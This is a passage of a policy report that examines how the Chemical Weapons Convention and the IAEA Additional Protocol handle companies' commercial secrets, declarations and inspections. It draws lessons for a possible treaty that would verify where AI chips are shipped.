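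If the distributor exports enough of its 12 tonnes, it has to report to BIS too. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* provides that the OPCW will not receive the details of trading companies or of plants below the declaration thresholds. BIS uses their figures only to compile national totals of how much of each chemical the United States made, imported and exported, and how much it traded with each country. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) confirms that national totals need no information on individual shipments or companies.

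A similar system for chips would leave distributors' records with their own governments, so inspectors would have to trust those governments about small buyers, who are the easiest to hide.

Many members have not passed the laws that make reporting compulsory. OPCW (2024) counted 112 states with full legislation on reporting Schedule 2 production and 15 with partial legislation, so about a third of members have none. Most of those probably have little chemical industry. A chip agreement could work with far fewer national laws, because few states have chip vendors or large data centres, but a missing law in one of them, such as Taiwan or Malaysia, would do more damage.

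### Less detail for less dangerous chemicals

The treaty asks for more about chemicals that are closer to being weapons.

| Chemicals | Amount a plant declares | What the declaration reveals about buyers | Inspectors' access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Exact | The recipient, quantity and purpose of each transfer | Set by an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Exact | The type of buyer at home and the country for exports | "As appropriate", to check production and rule out diversion |
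| Schedule 3, such as triethanolamine | One of five ranges | Whether the plant uses the chemical itself or sells it | Only if the inspectors and the state agree |
| Other organic chemicals | One of three ranges | Nothing | Only if the inspectors and the state agree |

Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no commercial use, and each member country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. No American industrial plant currently makes enough of them to require a declaration.

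Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in much larger amounts. Triethanolamine, for instance, is used in cosmetics and detergents but can also be used to make mustard agents. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a plant declares its production as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more than 100,000. Plants that made 1,100 and 9,900 tonnes would therefore declare the same range, and a competitor who saw both declarations could not tell which plant had made more.

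The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. The production ranges for these plants are under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and above 10,000 tonnes. Most declared plants fall into this category. In India, they made up 602 of the 680 declared facilities in 2023, according to NACWC, its national authority. BIS notes that most of the declarations it receives give only site details and production ranges.

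Ranges would protect a chip vendor's market share just as well, but they would be too imprecise for a chip count. If a country declared 100,000 chips and a vendor reported delivering between 100,000 and 1,000,000 to it, inspectors could not tell whether any were missing. Chemical inspectors can work with ranges because they mainly use them to decide which plants to visit, but a chip count needs figures like those for Schedule 2.

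Plants in the less dangerous categories also get few visits. Each year, a state can receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. This limit covers Schedule 3 and other chemical plants together. India has 642 such plants, so the formula gives 35 inspections and the limit of 20 applies. If all the plants were eligible and the OPCW used its full allowance, each could expect a visit about once every 32 years. Inspectors must give 120 hours' notice and normally leave within 24 hours of starting.

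National laws can weaken the system further. Member states agreed in 2000 that mixtures containing more than 30% of a Schedule 3 chemical should be reported. But the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts American companies from routine reporting and inspection for any mixture containing less than 80%. A 50% mixture would therefore meet the OPCW's guideline for reporting, but an American company would not have to report it routinely. Chip negotiators would have to write their threshold into the treaty, or each country could decide for itself which chips were powerful enough to report.

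### Does any declaration name a customer?

Only the Schedule 1 rules regularly provide recipients' names. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, members must declare each year the recipient of every international transfer. Both governments must also notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, with an exception for tiny medical samples of one toxin. Facilities that make these chemicals must name the other domestic facilities they supply.

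This resembles the transaction record that chip inspectors might want, and it shows that states will accept such reporting for very dangerous goods. But the amounts are small and the recipients are mostly laboratories, so the reports reveal little about anyone's commercial customers, whereas Nvidia would be reporting on its main business.

As an exception, the treaty requires a state that has made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946 to declare where it delivered them, if it knows. Negotiators were thus willing to ask for destinations when they had a specific reason to suspect a weapons programme.

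Customers' names also appear on the certificates for exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the treaty. The form lists each end user, its address and the quantity it will receive, and both the end user and an official of its government must sign it. The exporting state keeps the certificate and does not have to send it to the OPCW. A chip agreement could keep end users' names on file in the same way, without giving them to the inspectorate, but inspectors would then need a right to ask for the file.

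Inspectors may still come across customer lists during a visit. The OPCW gives "a detailed list of customers, and individual quantities sold to them" as an example of highly sensitive market information. Such a list usually stays at the plant, and inspectors may use it only while they are there.

### When two countries' figures disagree

The OPCW checks trade declarations without using customers' names. It compares what one country says it exported with what the other says it imported, and writes to both if the figures differ. In an invented example in the handbook, one country declares exports of 20 tonnes of triethanolamine while its trading partner declares imports of 100 tonnes.

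Such mismatches are common. The OPCW calls them "a major issue" that has lasted for years despite attempts to fix it. Some governments lack the laws to collect all the data, and some traders do not know they have to report. Others report the wrong chemical or unit of weight. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporting and importing countries declare it for different years.

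Countries also disagreed about what counted as an import or export. In 2008, eleven years after the treaty took effect, they adopted voluntary guidelines that count physical movements and ignore countries a shipment only passes through. Under those guidelines, a server that a vendor bills to Singapore and ships from Taiwan to Malaysia would be a Taiwanese export to Malaysia. A chip agreement should define both terms from the start, because billing addresses have caused so much trouble in Nvidia's accounts.

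When the OPCW reports a mismatch, each national authority first checks its own declaration, then checks customs and licence records, and then asks the companies involved. It may then compare individual shipments with the other country's authority. Some countries' confidentiality laws forbid sharing these details. A few of these countries instead ask the domestic company to contact its trading partner, which can then report to its own government. These countries may also be able to give the port and approximate date of arrival without naming anyone.

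Chip inspectors could use this procedure to narrow down a discrepancy before they ask for any customer's name. But it works best for honest mistakes, because two governments or two companies that both want to hide a sale can report matching false figures.

### Secrecy inside the OPCW

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. A member state can mark anything it submits as confidential, and the OPCW sorts confidential material into three classes by how much harm a leak could do.

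| Class | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine correspondence, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, less sensitive information about sales and costs |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, customer lists with quantities |

Declarations can fall into any of the three classes, depending on how sensitive the state considers them. If the state leaves a field on the form unmarked and gives no other instruction, the OPCW treats that field as unclassified, so a company relies on its government to mark the form correctly.

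OPCW staff may see confidential material only if they need it for their work. The OPCW must store information, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. It must tell a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Inspectors may not record anything they happen to learn that is irrelevant to compliance. All staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the treaty forbids unauthorised disclosure after that too.

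A state can send documents to the OPCW through the organisation's secure electronic system, or its accredited representative can deliver them by hand after making an appointment and showing an identity card. The OPCW asks members not to send classified material by ordinary email, post or courier.

Other members can ask for some of the data on plants. China, for example, could learn the Ohio plant's name, owner, address and main activities, and that it makes thiodiglycol. The rules on these requests exclude the plant's production, capacity, exports and types of buyer. Governments that receive confidential information must protect it at the level the OPCW has set, but the OPCW counted only 119 states with full legislation on confidentiality and 9 with partial legislation.

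Companies have less protection once a secret leaks. The OPCW's director-general must investigate when there is enough evidence of a breach or a member state alleges one. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. But the Confidentiality Annex provides that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for its staff's breaches.

The member states appoint a Confidentiality Commission, which considers breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. The OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019) places its rules and breach procedures in a single policy. Members later approved the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* and amended them in 2013. Because the Annex describes disputes between a state and the OPCW, a company would probably have to persuade its government to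 take up its case.

### What Congress added

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, about 18 months after the United States joined the treaty. The act gave American companies protections that the treaty did not.

The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* lets inspectors examine records, files and papers that are relevant to whether a plant has complied. They may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data, or "sales and marketing data (other than shipment data)", unless the treaty requires it. So inspectors at the Ohio plant could ask for delivery notes, but generally not for price lists or sales forecasts.

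A delivery note normally names the buyer, and the law does not settle whether the plant may hide the name. Inspectors could argue that they need it to rule out diversion, which is one of the aims of a Schedule 2 inspection. The company could answer that the quantity and date are enough to check its books. BIS's regulation *Confidential Business Information* lets the American officials who accompany the inspectors withhold information they decide is unnecessary for the inspection. A chip law could copy the phrase about shipment data, since it clearly separates deliveries from prices, but it should state whether shipment data includes the recipient's name.

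If the owner refuses to let inspectors in, the government needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge can issue an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, which one member state demands because it suspects another of cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Only federal officials can apply for either warrant, so inspectors depend on the host government to go to court. The warrant requirement is consistent with the Supreme Court's later decision about hotel registers.

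The Act also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad. If Congress put a similar veto in a chip law, China would surely claim one too, and each country could then block inspections of the data centres the other most wanted to see.

Once the government has a company's confidential data, the rules for disclosure depend on who wants them:

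- **The OPCW and other member states** receive whatever the treaty entitles them to.
- **Congressional committees** with jurisdiction can demand the data in writing, much as they can demand export-control records, but may not normally disclose them.
- **Other federal agencies** receive the data to enforce this Act "or any other law".
- **The public** cannot get them under the Freedom of Information Act unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. It must then normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects.

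The U.S. Code makes disclosure to the OPCW mandatory, so BIS does not have to decide each time whether disclosure serves the national interest. The general export-control law does not impose this duty. Vendors might worry more about the clause on disclosure to other agencies, because a record they supplied for a chip count could become evidence in a smuggling or tax case.

An American official who knowingly leaks protected data faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The same penalty applies to OPCW staff, but prosecutors could use it against an inspector only if the director-general lifted the inspector's immunity. During ratification, the Senate arranged to withhold American funding if the organisation refused to lift immunity for someone who had stolen business secrets.

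The Act also lets a company sue the United States for compensation if an OPCW inspector's action amounts to a taking of its property (22 U.S.C. 6713). The company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to obtain redress through diplomacy. The company must then make an initial case that inspectors took or revealed its information without permission. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim.

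Giving chip vendors a similar claim would fill the gap that general takings law leaves when foreign inspectors leak a company's data. But American taxpayers would then have to pay for an international body's security failures, and the compensation for a leaked list of Nvidia's customers and prices could be large.

As an extra precaution, the government's policy is to mark all plant data in its declarations as "protected". It marks confidential data that inspectors see during visits as "protected" or "highly protected", according to BIS. Because the marking in declarations is uniform, companies don't have to argue for secrecy plant by plant, but a plant's address gets the same label as its output.

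### Why chemical companies accepted inspections

Companies had much the same fears as chip vendors would. In a 1997 advisory to clients, republished as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro listed the loss of trade secrets first among companies' main concerns. It expected the treaty to affect about 100 American facilities that dealt with Schedule 2 chemicals, 1,000 firms with Schedule 3 chemicals and 3,000 other manufacturers. The firm, writing before Congress created the new claim, warned that suing over a lost secret would be expensive and would probably not cover the loss.

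The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, lobbied for the treaty. Companies had been advising negotiators since the 1980s and had taken part in trial inspections, so they could object to intrusive procedures before those became law. In 1989 industry representatives from many countries met governments in Canberra and publicly supported a ban. Companies also didn't want to be known as suppliers to Iraq's chemical weapons programme.

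Trade gave them a more immediate reason. From April 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, apart from some dilute products and consumer goods. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with many conditions.

BIS also tested draft forms with companies and added clearer definitions and flow charts after they complained. In March 2025, the Commerce Department asked for public comments on renewing the forms and received none, according to its *Supporting Statement*. It had also approved only two special inspection agreements for American plants. This suggests that most companies now regard the system as routine, though the lack of comments is weak evidence that they would accept more intrusive questions.

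Chip vendors would have some of the same incentives. If an agreement barred sales to non-members, as the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It does, Nvidia would want its main markets to join. But the chemical industry gave up almost nothing it wanted to sell, because sarin had almost no commercial use, while an agreement that limited AI chips would restrict Nvidia's most profitable product. Nvidia might therefore oppose inspections even if it trusted the inspectors with its customer list.

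### Inspections, leaks and spies

In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections of chemical plants a year. By its 25th anniversary in 2022, it had completed more than 4,000. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest tool against a hidden site.

The OPCW's best-known breach of confidentiality involved internal documents from its investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, not trade secrets. The documents leaked in 2019, and in February 2020 investigators concluded that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The two men disputed how the organisation had reached its findings on the attack.

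Outsiders have also tried to break into the OPCW's network. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of a hired car. The Netherlands expelled them and made the case public that October. The officers were probably not looking for chemical companies' sales figures, because the OPCW was then working on the suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England.

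There is no public case of a company proving that the OPCW leaked its trade secrets, or of the Confidentiality Commission ruling on such a claim. That is encouraging after so many inspections, but a company that had lost a secret might prefer to keep the loss quiet, and the OPCW holds little that a competitor would pay for. An inspectorate that held the names, orders and delivery addresses of every large AI developer would be a much more attractive target for share traders as well as spies.

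### Plants stay put, but chips move

Chemical inspectors mostly want to know what a plant is doing. They can look at its pipes and reaction vessels, take samples, and check for chemicals that should not be there, all without information about customers. A chip count depends on what happened to the chips after they left the factory, so a visit to TSMC would not show whether 3,000 processors were still in Johor.

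The Schedule 2 inspections come closest to a chip count, because inspectors also check that nobody has diverted the chemical. At the Ohio plant, they could add the 47 tonnes on the delivery notes to the 3 tonnes in stock and compare the sum with the 50 tonnes produced. A match would show that the chemical had left the plant as declared, but not what the buyers did with it.

Chips are in some ways easier to track than chemicals because they have serial numbers, whereas one tonne of thiodiglycol is hard to tell from another. But an ink maker uses up its thiodiglycol within months, while a chip can work for years and change hands several times. Inspectors would therefore need to know about resales as well as the original delivery.

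The treaty is weakest on resales. A site that only imports, exports or repackages a Schedule 2 chemical, or distributes it in smaller lots, does not have to declare itself. If the Ohio distributor sold its 12 tonnes to 40 small American customers, each would receive 300 kilograms, below the one-tonne threshold for declaring its use, so the OPCW would not hear about any of them. A chip distributor could supply a hidden cluster of 640 H100s in the same way, by selling 16 to each of 40 front companies, with every buyer within the proposed limit.

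## How did the IAEA Additional Protocol treat commercial secrets?

Nuclear inspectors learn more about individual sales than chemical inspectors do. Under agreements based on the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, governments report every export of certain nuclear equipment, including where the buyer will use it. Chip inspectors would want much the same record. Governments and nuclear inspectors also have decades of practice protecting secrets during visits, although their best-known disputes have been about machine designs rather than customers.

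### From uranium to equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not use civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept IAEA safeguards. Under these safeguards, a government declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors weigh and sample the material to check whether any is missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. Until then, they had mostly audited what Iraq chose to declare. Chip inspectors would have the same problem if they visited only declared data centres.

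The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) was a response to this failure. It is a template for a second agreement that a country adds to its existing safeguards agreement, and it covers the equipment for making nuclear material as well as the material itself. Countries can decline to sign. According to an IAEA booklet from about 2020, 136 states had a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

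All five nuclear powers have tailored versions of the Additional Protocol, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). They could choose which of the model protocol's measures to adopt, while other countries under full safeguards have to accept all of them. A chip agreement could not give the United States and China the same choice, because each would mainly want to check the other.

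### What governments report

Article 2.a.(iv) requires a government to declare every location where anyone carries out one of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge parts, reactor control rods or nuclear-grade graphite. The government must describe the scale of each operation and update the information once a year, but it does not have to name the manufacturer's customers.

Article 2.a.(ix) covers exports of listed equipment and materials, from complete reactors to coolant pumps. For each export, the exporting government reports the item, the quantity, the export date, and where in the receiving country it is meant to be used. These reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. If the IAEA asks, the importing country has 60 days to confirm the details.

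Suppose a Japanese company ships four coolant pumps to a power station in South Korea on 10 February. Japan must tell the IAEA about the pumps and name the power station by 30 May. If the IAEA then asks South Korea and learns that only three arrived, it can ask both governments about the missing pump. In the chemical system, inspectors would start with two national totals for the whole year and would not know which shipment caused the difference.

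The table compares the chemical and nuclear reports with a chip vendor's customer record. The last column shows the American form for nuclear exports, which requires more information than the model protocol does.

| Customer record | Schedule 2 chemical declaration | Export report under the model protocol | American export form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes | Yes | Yes, with serial or model number |
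| Quantity | Total for the year | For each export | For each export |
| Date | Year only | Yes | Yes |
| Destination | Country | Place of intended use | Street address |
| Buyer's name | No | Not expressly required | Yes |
| Price | No | No | No |

The protocol requires the government to report, which then has to pass a law or regulation to get the information from its companies. An exporter therefore gives the information to its own government under its own country's law.

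For chips, the biggest gap would be domestic sales. If the Japanese company had sold its pumps to a power station in Osaka, Japan would have had no export to report. The European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other members widens this gap because it covers only exports that leave the European nuclear community, so a sale from France to Germany does not count.

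Resales are easier to follow if they cross a border. If a Malaysian company sold listed equipment to Thailand, Malaysia would have to report a new export, if it had a protocol in force. But the company could sell the equipment to another Malaysian firm without anyone telling the IAEA. Under a chip rule modeled on this one, inspectors would learn if 3,000 processors went from Johor to Bangkok, but not if they went to a warehouse across town.

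The protocol deals better than the chemical treaty with buyers who split their orders. Governments must report exports of heavy water, which some reactors use, only above a threshold, but that threshold applies to the total sent to one country in any 12-month period. Under a similar rule for chips, if 40 front companies in Malaysia each bought 16 H100s, their orders would count as one delivery of 640. The exporting government would have to add up the orders, since the front companies might use different vendors. Buyers could still stay below the threshold by spreading their orders over several exporting or importing countries.

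### How inspectors check the reports

The IAEA may not verify this information "mechanistically or systematically". If something in the reports is unclear or inconsistent, it can ask to visit a manufacturer of listed equipment or a place the importing country has confirmed as a destination. It normally has to let the government explain first, and then give at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons.

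Once there, inspectors may examine "safeguards relevant production and shipping records", so they can compare the manufacturer's delivery note with the recipient's. This rule does not cover distributors that export equipment but neither make nor import it, and a chip agreement would need to cover them. A government that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as supplying copies of the records.

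The protocol also lets inspectors ask to take samples at any location they name, because uranium can leave traces on surfaces long after someone has moved it. Chips leave no such traces, so inspectors who arrived at an empty data centre would depend much more on paperwork.

IAEA staff also compare government reports with outside sources. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how an analyst checks quantities, dates, locations, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. The analyst's sources include national trade statistics and the United Nations' Comtrade database. When something does not match, the IAEA can question the government or carry out an inspection. Trade statistics would be less useful for AI chips because customs categories cover many kinds of processor and computer, so lacking vendors' records would hinder a chip inspectorate more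 than it hinders the IAEA.

### The secrecy rules

Safeguards agreements protected companies' secrets even before the Additional Protocol. Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the 1970s template for those agreements, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also bars the agency from passing what it learns to other states, with narrow exceptions for the agency's governing board and for summaries that the countries concerned have agreed to publish. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets other members request some information about individual plants.

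American and Chinese officials might find such a ban hard to accept in a chip agreement. If the inspectorate reported that China's declaration was accurate, American officials would have to trust that conclusion without seeing the sales records behind it.

Paragraph 8 allows the IAEA to ask for only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The state can then keep the document, as long as inspectors can return to examine it again.

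Inspectors could likewise read a vendor's customer list without copying it, as American audit inspectors agreed to do with some Chinese papers. The vendor would have less to fear from hacks of the inspectorate's headquarters. But inspectors reading Nvidia's invoices in California could not easily match them with a server maker's delivery notes in Taiwan unless they could take away at least the serial numbers and quantities.

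Article 7 of the 1997 protocol added managed access, which lets a government ask for special arrangements to protect commercially sensitive information during a visit. The government can tell the IAEA in advance where it may want them. The arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the site is not hiding nuclear material or activities.

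If Article 7 were applied to a sales ledger, it would probably let the vendor hide its prices and its sales to countries outside the inquiry, but it would not let the vendor hide the delivery address that inspectors had come to check. Buyers' names would be harder to settle, since inspectors might need them only when chips were missing. The article doesn't list what a company may hide, so the government and the inspectors have to negotiate that.

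Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial secrets. The IAEA's board approves the regime and periodically reviews it. The regime must cover how staff handle confidential information, their conditions of employment and what happens after a breach. Unlike the American law on chemical inspections, the article does not give companies a way to claim compensation.

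The IAEA has had leaks and break-ins, though none of the best-known ones involved a company's sales records. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo stole the email addresses of scientists who had worked with the agency from an old server and published them. In 2013 the agency disclosed that malware had infected some of its computers, but said its own network had not lost data. Journalists routinely obtain its restricted reports on Iran soon after it sends them to member governments. Because those reports reach many people outside the agency, there is good reason to keep customer names out of anything an inspectorate circulates to its members.

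### What American companies have to report

In December 2006, Congress passed a law to carry out the American protocol, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. BIS collects most of the information from industry under Parts 781 to 786 of its regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and nuclear exports, collects much of the rest.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 783.1 Reporting requirements* requires companies to report civil research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of listed equipment, and uranium mining. Their annual reports are due by 31 January, but a company with nothing new to report can submit a short form saying so. Importers report only when the IAEA asks about a purchase and BIS passes the question on. They then have 30 days to reply, which leaves the government about a month to meet its own deadline.

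Exporters report every quarter, as foundries now do to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for some of their customers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 110.54 Reporting requirements* sets the deadline at the 15th of the month after the quarter ends. BIS's *Additional Protocol Report Form AP-13* requires a separate form for each export, with the serial or model number, quantity, date, name of the importing company and address where it will use the item.

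A chip vendor could fill in almost the same form for each delivery. American companies accepted the nuclear version, but that is only modest evidence that chip vendors would agree. Coolant pumps and reactor vessels sell in small numbers to buyers that everyone in the industry knows, so the nuclear forms reveal much less than Nvidia's would.

Under the NRC's *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company may ask the commission not to send the IAEA particularly sensitive information that the company normally keeps confidential. The company must identify the passage and explain why it should stay in the country. The commission weighs the company's competitive position against America's duty to cooperate. If it agrees to the request, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the document. This procedure implements paragraph 8 and would suit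 a customer list well.

The U.S. Code's *§ 8131. Protection of confidentiality of information* (2021) exempts these reports from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Unlike the chemical law, it has no exception for releases in the national interest.

If a company refuses to let inspectors in, BIS applies for an administrative warrant, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 784.2 Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access*. American officials accompany the inspectors and may remove papers from offices or cover equipment and displays. If these measures keep inspectors from getting the information they came for, the officials must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to get it. A company that expects problems can ask the government to negotiate an arrangement with the IAEA for its site, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 784.5 Subsidiary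 arrangements*.

U.S. law protects the government's own secrets more firmly than those of companies. The U.S. Code's *§ 8161. Protection of certain information* bars officials from declaring any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening it to inspection under the protocol. The United States could accept this exclusion in the nuclear case because the treaty lets it have nuclear weapons anyway.

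A similar exclusion would do much more harm to a chip count. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories run some of the largest American supercomputers, and China could exclude its military's data centres on the same grounds. If 20,000 chips went to such a site, they would appear in vendors' records but not in the declaration, and inspectors could not visit to check that the chips were there.

### The centrifuge plants

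Secrecy caused the most trouble at plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms, which sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. Operators connect many centrifuges into groups called cascades. A plant built to make reactor fuel can also make material for weapons if its operator changes how the centrifuges are connected or passes the uranium through the cascades several times.

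Inspectors therefore wanted to see inside the cascade halls. The owners feared that inspectors would learn how the machines worked, which could help competitors and countries that wanted a bomb. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American national laboratory PNNL, a former inspector recalls that staff at the Dutch plant in Almelo refused to let the IAEA in. Inspectors could work outside the halls, but from there they could not confirm that the plant was enriching uranium no further than it had declared.

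In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. In early 1983 they settled on what Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* calls "limited-frequency unannounced access".

Inspectors gave up the right to enter the cascade halls whenever they liked, but they could still make a limited number of unannounced visits, so an operator could not know when it would be safe to cheat. They also continued their usual checks outside the halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes one of the instruments the project wanted for the visits, a "go/no-go" radiation test that would show whether the enrichment of the gas in a pipe was within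 the permitted range, without giving the exact level.

A vendor could give inspectors a similar yes-or-no answer about whether its deliveries to a country exceeded the declared number. But that answer would depend on the accuracy of the vendor's sales records, whereas a radiation detector measures the gas directly.

The project also recommended applying the same approach to every holder of the technology, so no company could complain that inspectors had learned more about its machines than about a competitor's. Nvidia would have the same complaint if inspectors read its invoices but accepted only totals from Huawei.

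Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, uses released government documents to show that arguments over access had already delayed a model approach for more than a decade. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared an enrichment venture and tried to agree on a joint position, but by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for Almelo. Walker nevertheless thinks the limited access the three countries eventually agreed on, together with their continued partnership, was worth more than a separate Dutch deal.

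Chip records would create a similar problem, because a foundry, a designer and a buyer in three countries may each regard the same order as their own secret. The Dutch could at least decide who entered a building in the Netherlands, but if Taiwan gave inspectors TSMC's records without consulting the United States, it would also reveal information belonging to American designers.

### Brazil's screens

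Brazil, which had not taken part in the Hexapartite project, built a centrifuge plant at Resende. In early 2004 IAEA inspectors found parts of the plant covered up. Brazilian officials acknowledged this but said they did not have to disclose every detail of the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. Agência Brasil reported that, according to the science ministry, only the centrifuges were closed to inspectors.

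Brazil argued that it had a valuable new design, which used two magnetic bearings where other centrifuges used one. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* says the country reportedly feared it would have only two hours to hide the sensitive parts before inspectors came in. On 19 October, officials showed inspectors the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. The pipes mattered because they could show how the machines were connected.

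The two sides reached an agreement in principle that November. According to Squassoni and Fite, the compromise apparently let Brazil cover the bearings in the first part of the plant, which had four cascades, but required it to redesign the casings for later parts. In return for seeing less of the machines, inspectors got extra seals and cameras at key points where gas entered and left the cascades. IAEA director-general Mohamed ElBaradei said the deal would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercially sensitive information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

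Inspectors had some leverage because Brazil wanted to start the plant. The Brazilian government said the agreement satisfied the safeguards conditions for introducing uranium gas. A chip inspectorate would have less leverage over buyers who had already installed their chips.

Critics doubted that the new measures were enough. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* argued that inspectors who could not see the machines could only compare the uranium that went in with the uranium that came out. Every plant has some material that it can't account for, and the amount grows with the size of the plant. If the accounts were uncertain by 0.2%, a pilot plant that processed one tonne could lose track of two kilograms, and a plant that processed 100 tonnes could lose track of 200 kilograms.

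The same arithmetic applies to chips. If vendors sold five million chips in a year and faults, returns and clerical errors left 1% of them unaccounted for, the missing 50,000 would be enough for a very large hidden data centre. Inspectors would therefore need either unusually accurate totals to compare or the right to follow up on individual deliveries.

The Wisconsin Project also suspected that Brazil was less worried about industrial spies than about revealing where its design had come from. Squassoni and Fite mention rumours that Brazil had secretly obtained a German or Pakistani design, while a minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Because of the screens, outsiders could not tell who was right. A government could likewise cite customer confidentiality to hide a buyer, and inspectors would find it just as hard to tell a real commercial secret from an excuse.

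At Resende, inspectors could do much of their work without knowing how the bearings were made. The important difference in a chip investigation is that the buyer's name may be both the commercial secret and the information inspectors need.

### Asking companies about suspicious buyers

After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq depended heavily on manufacturers' records. A former IAEA official explains the method in PNNL's *Iraq and Illicit Procurement*. Inspectors wrote down the model and serial number of almost every relevant machine they found. They then asked, through the manufacturer's home state, when the company had sold it and what else had gone to Iraq. If they had found one machine and the company had sold five, they asked Iraq for the other four.

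Chip inspectors who found a few hundred undeclared processors could likewise ask the vendor for the buyer's name and other orders. But inspectors in Iraq had unusually strong powers because the country had lost a war and was under United Nations sanctions.

Sales records could also mislead. Iraq bought a machine for making centrifuge rotors, but sanctions stopped it from arriving. Inspectors eventually found it in an Austrian warehouse a few kilometres from their headquarters.

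The IAEA later tried to get such information before a secret programme had succeeded. The discovery of Libya's weapons programme in December 2003 exposed a large international network of suppliers, and in November 2004 the IAEA set up a unit to study nuclear trade. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), by the unit's head, describes a voluntary programme, begun in 2006, in which the IAEA invited governments to share information on export refusals and on suspicious purchase enquiries that companies had turned down.

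Export reports omit enquiries that do not lead to a sale. Suppose a buyer asks five companies for the same special pump, four refuse, and the fifth sells it under a false description. The four refusals may be the only accurate record of what the buyer wanted.

By the end of 2007, the IAEA had contacted about 20 states, and several were supplying information. Its staff had also wanted the board to ask all members to volunteer such data, along with relevant information from commercial suppliers, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendations. The main group of nuclear exporting countries told its members about export refusals but did not regularly report them to the IAEA.

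Britain also approached companies directly. According to the Arms Control Association, the government-sponsored Project Alpha began in 2011 and worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies over two years. Its work included collecting data on suspicious enquiries.

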